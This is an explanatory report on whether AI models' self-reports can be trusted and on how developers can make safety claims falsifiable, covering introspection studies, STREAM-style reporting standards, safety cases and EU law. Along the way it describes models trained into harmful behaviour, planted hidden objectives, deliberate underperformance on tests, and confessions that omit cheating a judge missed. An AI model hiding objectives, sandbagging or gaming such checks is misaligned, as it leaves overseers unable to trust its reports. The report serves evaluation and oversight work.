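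The three models that called themselves aligned still rated their own misalignment between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the original model's 0.04. A forced choice between two extremes can therefore hide a change that a scale would show. Weckauff and colleagues found a similar split in initial experiments with a Llama model. Their early analysis of Qwen's internal activations also suggested that the model represents harmful behaviour and self-assessment almost independently, in which case one could change without the other.

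Self-reports also differ from behaviour in ordinary models that nobody has deliberately corrupted. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a questionnaire about habits that vary between AI models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Earlier studies had used human personality tests, so their weak results might only have shown that human traits don't suit AI models. Each of the 25 models answered the 300 items 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour.

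The questionnaire was very consistent, but it hardly predicted the human ratings. The average correlation was 0.09 (range −0.07 to 0.18). The correlation was highest for talkativeness, at 0.40. It was −0.14 for caution, although the raters agreed fairly well about which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

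Contreras also compared the self-reports with ratings by other AI models. On how well a model adapts to and engages with its user, self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it suggests that a company that checked its models' self-descriptions only against AI judges' ratings might find them well supported merely because both reflect the same idea of a good assistant.

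### How the results could fit together

Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within one model, while Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model before and after damaging training. A self-rating of 0.6 instead of nearly zero reveals a large overall change, but it doesn't help predict whether the model will lie more about medicine or about money. A model's self-reports can therefore give some information about a drastic overall shift even if they give little about its behavior in particular situations.

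Contreras also compared whole models and found almost nothing, so the size of the difference between the models being compared probably matters too. Ordinary commercial models have all learned to act as helpful assistants, and they describe themselves that way. Training that raises harmfulness from 0.07 to 0.71 creates a much larger gap than is usual between two released products.

A model might also report such a shift correctly without observing itself. Weckauff and colleagues discuss the idea that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that later training selects one of them. Training on harmful advice would then make a malicious character more likely. That character would call itself evil when asked, for the same reason that it gives harmful advice, as an actor playing a villain can answer in character without introspection. The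 answer would be right if training had changed the whole character, but not if it had changed the behaviour and left the self-description mostly intact. Nobody has yet explained why training on harmful financial advice changes both, while training on harmful legal advice mostly changes only the behaviour.

The experiments of Binder and colleagues are narrower still. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model predicting its next response can draw on the same computation that would produce the response. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, so it may have no such computation to draw on when predicting that rate.

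If this account is right, an admission is more informative than a denial. Three of the six harmful models in Weckauff and colleagues' forced-choice test called themselves misaligned. Suppose that a tenth of all models were harmful, that half of those admitted it and that no harmless model called itself harmful. An admission would then make it certain that a model was harmful, while a denial would lower the probability only from 10 percent to 5.3 percent. Six models built for an experiment can't establish the real proportions, but developers should investigate if a newly trained model calls itself malicious, and they still have to test a model that calls itself harmless.

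### Rating an inner state

A model's ratings of its own inner states, such as contentment or interest, are harder to check than how often it gives in to a user. Developers already use such ratings in AI welfare assessments. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared these ratings with measurements taken inside the model.

To build a linear probe for happiness, they told a model to act happy and then sad, recorded its internal activations each time, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference defines a direction, and the probe's happiness score at any later moment is how far the activations point in that direction. They built similar probes for interest, focus and impulsiveness in eight models with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. To check the probes, they pushed a model's activations along each direction. Another AI model could usually tell which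 of two responses they had pushed towards, say, "happy".

Each model then held 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, in a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked the model how happy it was "right now" on a scale from 0 to 9. They read the probe twice, once over the model's last response and once at the start of its answer to the rating question.

The ratings were related mainly to probe scores read after the question. Averaged over the models, a difference of one standard deviation in the probe score went with a difference of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating when the probe was read before the question, and of 0.09 to 0.33 when it was read afterwards. Where the relationship was positive and statistically significant, the earlier score explained 2.0 percent of the variation in ratings and the later score explained 13.6 percent. Over the ten turns,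 ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the corresponding probe scores fell.

The question about emotion shifted the probed state by a median of about 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point in an ordinary next turn. A question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as much. Interrupting a conversation with a request for a number therefore seems to be enough to cause the shift, and the emotional subject isn't what causes it. The answer then mostly reflects the state after the interruption.

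Pushing a model's activations along a probe's direction changed the matching rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the ratings carry some information about the model's internal state. But they are unspecific. A rating was more strongly related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 cases, against about 8 expected by chance, although a finer comparison did find a slightly stronger relation to the matching probe. Martorell and Bianchi also asked each model how happy the user seemed. A model's rating of itself was related to its rating of the user almost as closely as to its rating of "the assistant", and for focus more closely. Like the results for the question about AI agents in general, this suggests that much of a model's answer about itself isn't about the model.

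The probes may capture the emotion a model expresses in its text rather than a separate inner state. The later reading also comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so it could partly reflect the number the model is about to give. The researchers used only one wording, and they tested fairly small models and compressed versions of them. Larger models within this range were no better, but that is weak evidence about the much larger models that developers put through welfare assessments.

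### "I may or may not have experiences"

Some AI assistants, when asked whether they are conscious, answer that they may or may not have experiences. Taken literally, this gives no more information than "Heron is aligned or it is not". If a person said they may or may not be in pain, we could still learn something from their answer, because someone with a toothache would normally say so. The same inference works for an AI system only if it would have answered differently had the facts been different.

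Training can break the connection between what a model says about its experiences and whether it has any. If a developer rewards the same hedged answer in every conversation, a model with experiences will give it as readily as one without them. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the answer carries no information about whether the model has experiences. A definite answer, such as "I have no experiences" or "I have experiences", is equally uninformative if training produces it whether or not it is true.

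The answer does reveal something about how the company trained the model. It may also be the most defensible answer to teach, because nobody knows how to establish whether an AI system has experiences, and a firm answer either way would claim too much. A better version would add that the model's training shaped this answer, so the listener shouldn't treat it as evidence of whether the model has experiences. Listeners need that fact to interpret the answer, much as readers of "Heron is safe, or our tests missed something" need to know how sensitive the tests were.

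Changing the prompt can also reverse a model's answer. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, asked seven models what, if anything, was "the direct subjective experience" of the current interaction. With no introduction, six of the seven never reported an experience in 50 trials each. When the researchers first told the models to focus on their own focus and to keep feeding their output back into their input, the same six reported experiences in 66 to 100 percent of trials. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, reported an experience every time, even without the introduction. When the models first wrote about Roman history instead, the six reported no experience.

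Berg and colleagues also altered a Llama model's internal features associated with deception and role-play. When they suppressed these features, the model said it was conscious almost every time, and when they strengthened them, it mostly denied it. The denials could be a performance that hides something, but the features could equally influence how readily a model accepts the premise of a strange prompt. The researchers say their findings are not direct evidence of consciousness. Blandfort and Pawar could check a model's answers about giving in to users by counting how often it did, but there is no measured rate of experience to compare these answers with.

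### The study of 115 models

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026), the largest study of trained denial, treats it as a safety problem. The study analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each conversation began with a question about what creative writing prompt the model would choose purely for its own enjoyment. The model then wrote a response to that prompt, described what its thinking had been like, and rated that thinking on 16 scales, such as "cool" to "warm" and "simulated" to "authentic". Other AI models, with some human checking, labelled whether the original model had denied having preferences or experiences.

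Models denied having preferences in 11.4 percent of the opening turns and denied having experiences in 18.0 percent of the final turns. The rates varied widely between models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models issued denials in 82 to 95 percent of conversations at both stages, while Meta's Llama models hardly ever did. GPT-5.1 went from 5 percent in the opening turn to 85 percent in the final one. DeTure argues that developers have taught their models to misrepresent themselves, and that nobody can trust such a model's reports about anything else, including its intentions and its safety.

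The data only partly support DeTure's account of a quiet consensus among the major companies that models should deny having experiences. Of the 115 models, 84 denied having experiences in no more than a quarter of conversations at either stage. DeTure also did not observe how the models were trained, but inferred it from their answers. The clustering of answers by company makes deliberate training plausible for some models, but a company's models also share data and writing style, which could produce similar answers without any policy on consciousness.

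Calling a denial a misrepresentation assumes that the denial is false. DeTure acknowledges having no way to know whether any model is conscious, and says that the benchmark measures the coherence of self-reports, not their accuracy. The supposed incoherence is that a model denies having preferences and then chooses a prompt. But a language model will produce a prompt when asked, whether or not it prefers that prompt to others. A researcher could test for a preference by offering the same alternatives many times in different orders and checking whether the model keeps choosing the same one.

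The final survey also invites a particular answer. It cites research on AI introspection, then asks the model to rate qualities that only something with a kind of inner life could have. A model that rejects the premise is counted as denying. DeTure concedes that a model that calls the question "genuinely uncertain" may get the same label.

The title comes from an analysis of 100 prompts chosen by models that had denied having preferences. These prompts often involved thresholds, libraries of unwritten prompts and stories aware of being stories, which DeTure interprets as consciousness in disguise. But the analysis doesn't compare them with prompts chosen by models that made no denial, a weakness also found in self-reports using the generic-subject question. If all language models tend to write about such themes, the themes aren't evidence about denial. In the only available comparison, models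 that had denied preferences chose prompts about consciousness in 31 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for models that had not.

DeTure also found that a denial in the final turn was roughly four to six times as likely after a denial in the opening turn. Pooling the conversations of all 115 models could produce this pattern by itself, since a few models deny nearly everything and many deny almost nothing. The most important claim, that training a model to deny experiences makes it less honest about other things, is untested, and DeTure lists it as future work. The differences between models and between stages are still useful evidence. When the denial rate goes from 5 to 85 percent within one conversation, the answer depends heavily on how the question is put, and readers shouldn't treat either figure as the model's considered view.

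### Training for honest self-reports

If ordinary training makes self-reports generic and flattering, other training might make them specific and honest. Blandfort and Pawar tried teaching four models facts about themselves. They measured how much each model tends to say "yes" regardless of the question, which varies a lot between models, and fine-tuned each model on its own results. They then asked each model about categories of question left out of the training.

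The models learned to describe their own behaviour. The correlation between DeepSeek V4 Flash's predictions and its own tendency rose from −0.17 before training to +0.72 afterwards, and Gemma's rose from +0.76 to +0.95. But the training also changed the models' behaviour. After training, Qwen 2.5's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and only 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly described how it behaved before training. A developer could measure the new behaviour and retrain the model, but each round of training might change it again.

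The gains hardly transferred to other questions. Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41, but its behaviour had also become more like that of other models, which made it easier to predict. Predictions made from other models' behaviour improved by 0.12, so at most about 0.29 of the gain was specific to Gemma. Predictions from the exact test items showed no consistent improvement in any of the four models. When the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model as Binder and colleagues had, its self-reports about bias improved only because its behaviour had become more typical.

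Two projects from late 2025 instead train models to be honest about particular actions. In OpenAI's work on confessions, a model answers a request and then writes a separate account of whether it broke any instructions. Training rewards this account only for honesty and leaves the reward for the original answer unchanged, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward. *Spilling the Beans* describes a simpler method, which fine-tunes models to admit factual mistakes when asked. According to Weckauff and colleagues, that training generalises to admitting hidden objectives. This kind of transfer is more useful than the kind Blandfort and Pawar found, because an evaluator usually can't supply training examples of the objective a model is hiding.

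Admitting a fault is probably easier than predicting a rate, because the model's earlier answer is still in its context and it doesn't have to predict its behavior across hundreds of other conversations. The weak point of the training is that somebody has to judge whether each confession is honest. If a model cheats in a way the judge doesn't notice, a confession that omits the cheating still receives the full reward, so the model learns to confess only what the judge would have caught.

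Confessions also need a version of the generic-subject control. An evaluator could give the same transcript to a different model and ask it to list the faults. If that model finds just as many, the confession is a convenient summary of the transcript but adds nothing to it. A better test is to ask about something the transcript doesn't reveal, such as an objective that researchers planted in training. The researchers know whether they planted one, so they can count how often the model reports the objective when it has one and how often it reports one when it doesn't.

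## What must a reporting standard require for a safety claim to be falsifiable?

Readers of an evaluation report seldom know what would make the developer's conclusion wrong, because the developer hasn't told them. By contrast, researchers who plant a hidden objective in a model know in advance which of its answers would be wrong. A falsification condition is a result that the developer says would have overturned the conclusion. Developers pre-register a test by recording beforehand how they will interpret each possible result. A reporting standard can ask for both, or it can ask developers only to describe what they did.

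### The four STREAM criteria that matter most

McCaslin and colleagues published the first version of STREAM in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Most of its 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks concern how testers built, ran and scored a test. The four in the table most directly affect whether a developer's conclusion could be shown to be false.

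| Criterion | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling in or out | Whether the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The scores that would count, the reason for choosing them, and when the developer chose them |
| Conclusions | The conclusion about capability or risk, and how it affected decisions | How much each test contributed, and any other important evidence |
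| Falsification | The results that would have changed the conclusion, especially to a higher risk | Whether the developer pre-registered them, in public or with a credible third party |
| Predictions | How performance might improve within 3 to 6 months, and what that implies for risk | The reasons, and a rough estimate of when a related model might reach a threshold |

A report gets 1 point if it contains everything in the middle column and all or most of the last column, 0.5 if it contains only what is in the middle column, and 0 otherwise.

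McCaslin and colleagues wrote a model answer for each criterion, using invented developers and results. In the example for ruling a capability in or out, a developer tests whether its model can solve laboratory problems like an expert. The developer registered in advance that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that the model can't, because novices with undergraduate science training score 60 percent and the multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60 percent or more would be only weak evidence that the model has the capability, and would lead to more tests. A reader given only the score would not know that a low result counts for much more than a high one.

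Developers usually draw their conclusions from several tests, so they also have to explain how the results combine. In the model answer on conclusions, a study of how much an AI model helps novices is the primary evidence, while a multiple-choice benchmark is only supporting evidence. Readers then know that a flaw in the novice study would threaten the conclusion and a flaw in the benchmark probably wouldn't.

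The model answer on falsification is more exact. The developer has placed its model below a risk tier called "Elevated Concern". It would have raised the model to that tier if at least three of these five statements had been true:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks.
- It improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers who try to get past its safeguards succeed at least 40 percent of the time.
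- Internal tests find a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that a safe release would need stricter safeguards.

The developer sent this list to the UK's AISI and its American counterpart before running the tests, so readers can tell what would make the rating wrong. If the report counts two of the statements as true, and outside testers then get past the safeguards in 45 percent of attempts, the count may rise to three. If it does, the developer would have to raise the rating or explain why it hadn't.

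Critics can also examine the rule itself. A model might improve novices' performance by 80 points and have safeguards that fail every time, yet meet only two of the five conditions and keep its lower rating. That looks like a mistake, and a critic can point it out before anyone builds such a model.

STREAM's example answer makes two predictions that readers could check, and find wrong, within months. The developer expects users to improve the model's performance on most chemical and biological tasks by a factor of about 1.3 within three to four months of release. It expects its next model to improve by a factor of 1.5 and to reach the higher tier by default. But STREAM also accepts predictions in words, and a prediction such as "performance may improve somewhat" would be compatible with almost any outcome.

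### Full marks without pre-registration

To earn STREAM's full point for falsification, a developer must state whether it pre-registered the conditions that would falsify its claim, but it doesn't have to have done so. A report can therefore get full marks for conditions that the developer chose after seeing the results. Such conditions are still somewhat informative, because outsiders may later find that the model meets them. But they don't show that the developer ever risked an unwelcome conclusion. For example, a developer that already knows its model improved novices' performance by 25 points can set the threshold for concern at 30.

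The total score can also hide a missing falsification condition. A report on a single benchmark with 23 applicable criteria could omit the condition and still score 22 points, or 96 percent. McCaslin and colleagues guard against this by treating a report as insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. They award half points only to recognise partial efforts. Readers who want to know whether a conclusion could have failed should check the falsification criterion before the total.

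### Judgement and fixed thresholds

Developers who judge the evidence as a whole may object to naming such results in advance, particularly while the science is young. For example, the US standards agency NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, open for comment until March 2026, and described the practices in it as preliminary.

Reed and colleagues therefore recommend publishing indicative, non-binding thresholds. McCaslin and colleagues likewise let developers change their pre-registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change.

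A stated rule can also leave room for judgement. Two of the five conditions in the STREAM example depend on judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a "major" increase in threat, and the panel's members can weigh the evidence as they like. The developer commits only to a procedure and to the number of votes needed.

Requiring several conditions also prevents one misleading benchmark from determining the conclusion. Suppose a dangerous model has a 70 percent chance of meeting each of the five conditions and a harmless one has a 10 percent chance. If the conditions are independent, 84 percent of dangerous models would meet at least three, compared with fewer than 1 percent of harmless ones. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a model that beats experts on benchmarks is probably also more useful to novices.

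STREAM has a criterion for reporting notable disagreements, which helps readers interpret a holistic verdict. In the model answer, three of the eight core members of the safety team dispute the rating, and an outside panel upholds it by two votes to one. Readers who know this have reason to trust the rating less than a unanimous one.

Indicative thresholds constrain developers less than binding ones. A developer whose model crosses one could offer a plausible reason why that didn't matter, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1's score on influence campaigns, and then do the same with its next model. If it finds a reason every time, its thresholds have no effect on its ratings. If the thresholds are published, readers can at least count how often this happens.

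### Standards that ask for disclosure

Two other recent proposals ask developers and auditors to disclose more, but don't require a claim that could fail.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting form for any kind of AI evaluation, with an emphasis on context. Auditors would report who they are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. These details affect how much weight a result deserves. If auditors chosen and paid by the developer found nothing in two days with a restricted version of Heron, that should reassure readers less than the same result from independent auditors who had two months and full access.

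Staufer and colleagues looked for this information in 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and 2025. They scored nine components from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Average scores were highest for limitations, at 1.30, and lowest for how the auditors were selected and paid, at 0.15. Only seven reports specified what access or resources the auditors had. Scores varied even within one company, with averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. No report stated obsolescence criteria, which are changes to a model or its use that would make the findings outdated.

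But an auditor could complete the whole form and still conclude that "Heron is safe, or our tests missed something". Staufer and colleagues score only how thorough a report's explanations are, so an auditor who admits that nobody reviewed the work and justifies why gets the full 2 points for review. An unfalsifiable conclusion may be easier to document than a specific one, because it needs little evidence.

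Few people fill in such forms, a problem that Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) try to solve in *Evaluation Cards*. Their software automatically collects published results and converts them to a common format. As of June 2026, it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It also traces each score to a particular test. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500.

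Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported scores using the same method, the scores differed by more than 5 percent about half the time. These gaps make even a precise claim hard to refute. If Heron's developer reports a score of 5 percent and an outsider gets 25 percent, the developer can blame a difference in settings unless it published the settings it used.

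No field on an evaluation card is compulsory. Ghosh and colleagues include pre-registration in their wider framework but leave it to separate registries, because demanding information that evaluators haven't published would discourage them from using the cards. Readers can report a wrong number to the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, which tracks versions when it makes corrections. This process makes false scores easier to correct, but it doesn't oblige a developer to say what the scores imply about safety.

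### Safety cases and their defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author divides the main claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can inspect. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. McCaslin and colleagues consider them an excellent example of connecting evidence to conclusions, though much more detailed than an evaluation report needs to be. They cite a 2024 template by Arthur Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Its users start from ways an attacker might use the model, derive test tasks from them, and connect the results to the main claim.

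The author can also list defeaters, which are findings that would undermine the argument. Suppose Heron's developer argues that Heron can't break into well-defended networks because it failed to break into 60 simulated ones. Several discoveries could defeat this argument:

- A customer has used Heron to break into a real network of this kind, so the claim is false.
- The simulator blocked attacks that should have worked, so the evidence is unreliable.
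- Heron deliberately underperformed, so its failures don't show that it lacks the ability.

Each of these is more useful than "our tests missed something", because investigators know what to look for. The developer can also report what it did to rule out each defeater, so readers can see which ones it has not ruled out.

However, a safety case can leave its main claim unfalsifiable. Its author may leave out the defeaters, or argue carefully that "the risk is acceptable" without defining "acceptable". Reviewers have to insist on a definite claim and a list of what would defeat it.

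### Rewriting "the model poses low cyber risk"

Suppose Heron's developer writes "Heron poses low cyber risk". The developer can make this claim falsifiable by adding a property, a model version, test conditions, a quantity with an interval, a threshold, a result that would contradict the claim, and a review date. All the numbers and dates in this example are invented.

The developer starts by replacing "cyber risk" with a property it can measure. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, which they can't. Cyber risk is a construct. A suitable criterion is how often Heron takes control of a simulated company network without human help. This is narrower than cyber risk, which also includes helping criminals write convincing emails, for example. The developer needs a separate claim for each danger and should list the dangers it hasn't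 tested.

Next it names the version, which is the copy of Heron saved on 12 January 2027, with its trained refusals removed because attackers may find ways around them. Without a named version, the developer could respond to any later break-in by saying it had tested a different Heron. If the developer releases a version it hasn't tested, under STREAM it should estimate how much that version differs in capability from the tested one.

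Under the test conditions, Heron gets five attempts at each of 60 networks that were not in its training data, with standard hacking tools and up to 48 hours per attempt. The developer counts a network as taken if any of the five attempts succeeds.

STREAM's example results show why a claim should specify such conditions. An invented model scores 47.3 percent on average in standard conditions. With additional software support, a larger computing budget and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7 percent. If the 60 percent limit from the laboratory example applied to this test, the developer's choice of conditions could determine whether the model passed.

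Publishing the conditions could help attackers copy the most effective setup. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers withhold sensitive details without losing points, if they give the details to an independent third party and include its attestation in the report. They also accept redacted examples of test questions. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for commercially valuable elicitation details, with the third party publicly confirming that the testers followed best practice. Heron's developer could publish the number of networks, the number of attempts and the counting rule, while a government institute checks the networks themselves.

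An attestation can be as uninformative as the claim it supports, though, as when a third party writes only "We reviewed the tests and found them adequate." It would be more informative if the third party confirmed that the developer registered its threshold before the test and that the published result matches the logs. The third party should also explain what would have made it refuse to sign.

The developer then reports that Heron took control of 3 of the 60 networks, or 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 14 percent. The interval is wide because 60 networks is a small sample. Under STREAM, developers should publish such an interval and the number of runs behind the figures.

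Reporting "5 percent" rather than "low" tells readers what the developer measured, and switching to "low" wouldn't remove any uncertainty. A critic might still call the figure falsely precise, since nobody knows how closely the simulated networks resemble real ones. McCaslin and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but their criteria partly address it. The interval shows how much the result could have varied by chance, and developers have to describe differences between the simulation and reality separately, as limitations.

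Whether an upper limit of 14 percent is reassuring depends on the threshold. The developer chooses 20 percent because newly qualified security testers took control of 20 percent of the same networks in the same time. It will claim that Heron is below the threshold only if the whole interval is. Comparing Heron with other AI models would be cheaper, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can have a ratchet effect. If each new model is acceptable as long as it is about as dangerous as the most capable existing one, the accepted level of danger can keep rising.

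The developer can use the number of networks and the threshold to calculate which results would contradict its claim, and it registers those results before the test.

| Networks taken, out of 60 | Registered conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Heron is below the threshold |
| 6 to 18 | The test can't settle it, so the developer treats Heron as above the threshold |
| 19 to 60 | Heron is above the threshold |

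Without the middle row, a developer whose model took ten networks could evade the standard by truthfully writing that it had found no clear evidence of a success rate above 20 percent. The rule also gives the claim a real chance of failing. Even if Heron's true success rate were 10 percent, half the threshold, it would take six or more networks 56 percent of the time. A developer that wants to lower that chance can test more networks, which narrows the interval and gives readers better evidence.

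Lastly, the claim needs a date of review, because users will find better ways to use Heron. The developer also names the events that would bring the review forward, which are the obsolescence criteria that Staufer and colleagues found in no report. The full claim reads:

> The copy of Heron saved on 12 January 2027, with refusals removed, took control of 3 of 60 unseen simulated company networks without human help (5 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 1 to 14). It had five attempts of up to 48 hours at each. We conclude that its success rate on such networks is below 20 percent, the rate of newly qualified security testers. Before the test, we registered with a government institute that six or more successes would overturn this conclusion. We will also withdraw it if independent testers repeat the test with the same copy and conditions on 60 new networks and Heron takes control of six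 or more. We will review it by 1 August 2027, or earlier if we retrain Heron or give it new tools.

This claim is much longer than "Heron poses low cyber risk", but a summary could shorten it to "below our 20 percent threshold for network attacks, with details in the appendix". The claim is also less reassuring, because it covers only one danger and shows that Heron sometimes succeeds.

### A complete form with a weak test behind it

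A developer could fill in all seven fields and still have a weak test. Suppose a fault in the test software often cut Heron's connection to the networks. The result of 3 out of 60 would then mostly reflect the fault, but the claim would read the same.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report can comply even if the tests or the judgements about risk are badly flawed. They therefore say nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. They want reports to contain enough detail for outside experts to find such flaws. To make superficial compliance harder, they replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the developer made the test, with specific ones, such as what experience the question writers had.

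Their approach works for flaws that are visible in a description, such as too few attempts, but it won't reveal a faulty connection that the developer hasn't noticed. A positive control, in which the developer tests a system known to be able to break into such networks, could reveal one. If that system succeeded on 55 of the 60, a broken connection would be unlikely to explain Heron's failures. None of STREAM's 28 criteria requires such a control, although a human baseline partly serves the purpose. A standard for rule-out claims should add an eighth field for the test's sensitivity and how the developer measured it.

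Independent reruns would also help, because a second team is unlikely to have the same fault in its software. This is another reason for the developer to state in the claim what result from outsiders would make them withdraw it.

### The same fields for self-reports

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM for benchmarks. This report proposes extending its fields to what AI systems say about themselves. The fields carry over well, with one addition. The table applies them to Heron's answer that it sometimes gives in when a user insists, especially on subjects it knows less well. The numbers are again invented.

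| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | How often Heron abandons a correct answer after a user objects once |
| Version | The copy saved on 12 January 2027, both for the questions about itself and for the test |
| Conditions | Heron predicts its rate in each of 20 subjects, and testers then measure it on 200 correct answers per subject |
| Quantity | The average gap between predicted and measured rates, with an interval |
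| Threshold | A gap of at most 5 percentage points |
| Comparison | The gap for a forecast based on how other AI assistants behave |
| Contradicting result | A gap above 5 points, or one no smaller than that of the comparison forecast |
| Date of review | After any further training |

The comparison is the addition, and it stops Heron from passing with an accurate description of the average assistant.

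The testers should record Heron's predictions before they measure anything. The developer shouldn't train Heron between the two steps, since that could change the behaviour Heron predicted. Someone other than Heron should choose the subjects and questions, just as someone other than the developer should choose the questions used to score the developer's forecasts.

For some self-reports, such as any answer about whether Heron has experiences, nobody can name a result that would contradict them. A developer that publishes such an answer should write "none known" in the field for contradicting results and shouldn't use the answer as evidence in a welfare assessment.

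## Does the law require safety claims that could turn out false?

As of late 2026, the law only partly required safety claims that could turn out false. The European Union and California both required large AI developers to report on the risks of their most powerful models, and both could penalise some false statements, but neither required developers to state publicly what result would prove a claim wrong. The European rules came closer, because developers that followed the EU's code of practice had to tell a regulator what would undermine their case for releasing a model. The American rules mostly penalised false or misleading statements, and a developer could reduce the risk of a penalty by being vague.

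### What goes into a European Model Report

The EU's AI Act imposes broad duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to turn these duties into detailed commitments. Signing it is voluntary, and a developer can comply with the Act in another way. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

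The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers models with "systemic risk". Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have them. By the time a signatory releases such a model, it must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which this justification "would no longer hold". These resemble falsification conditions, but they concern what could undermine the conclusion later. Under the STREAM checklist, a report should state which test results would have changed the conclusion. Heron's developer could satisfy the Code by writing that its justification would fail if a new tool doubled Heron's success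 at hacking, without revealing what score would have stopped the release. The developer also doesn't have to record the conditions before running its tests.

The Code also doesn't require the conditions to be measurable. A developer could write that its justification would no longer hold if its tests had missed something, which would repeat the empty disjunction in a legal document. The AI Office could object, because signatories agree to interpret their commitments in light of the Code's purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

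If a developer lists a precise condition and that condition is later met, the developer has a reason to repeat its full risk assessment and update the report. This gives developers an incentive to keep their lists short and vague. The benefit of doing so is limited, because under the Code other events can also require an update, such as a material change in the model's capabilities or a serious incident involving the model or a similar one. For its most capable models, a developer must normally send an updated report at least every six months.

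The Code is inconsistent about vague ratings. Developers must define measurable risk tiers, based on what a model can do, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. But developers may estimate the probability and severity of harm in words alone. The Code's examples include "moderate" and "probability: unlikely", which have the same problems as the "serious possibility" in the CIA's estimate.

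Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, so the AI Office could score these forecasts and easily identify a developer whose forecasts were repeatedly wrong.

The AI Office receives much of the detail that Reed and colleagues found missing from public reports in 2025. Signatories must explain how they elicited the model's abilities and scored each relevant test, and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. If Heron had behaved strangely in one run out of ten, five random runs would include a strange one only 41 percent of the time, but the AI Office can ask for more samples.

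The public receives much less, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, and developers can remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish the conditions that would undermine their justification. A security researcher could therefore discover that one of Heron's conditions had occurred without knowing that it was on the list.

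### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Under *Article 91* of the Act (European Commission), it can demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must specify the information required and the deadline for supplying it.

If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Office could therefore run its own deception scenarios on Heron and compare the results with the developer's. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk,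 the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request safeguards and, where necessary, to request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, refuses access for an evaluation, or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

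The word "incomplete" matters most for vague claims. Suppose the Commission asks Heron's developer how likely its tests were to detect deception, and the developer replies that either Heron is safe or the tests missed something. That reply can't be false, so a law against only false statements wouldn't cover it. But the Commission could treat it as incomplete because it doesn't answer the specific question asked.

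This penalty covers what developers tell the Commission but doesn't clearly extend to what they tell others. A developer could therefore give the AI Office a precise figure and still write "low" in its system card.

### The first requests

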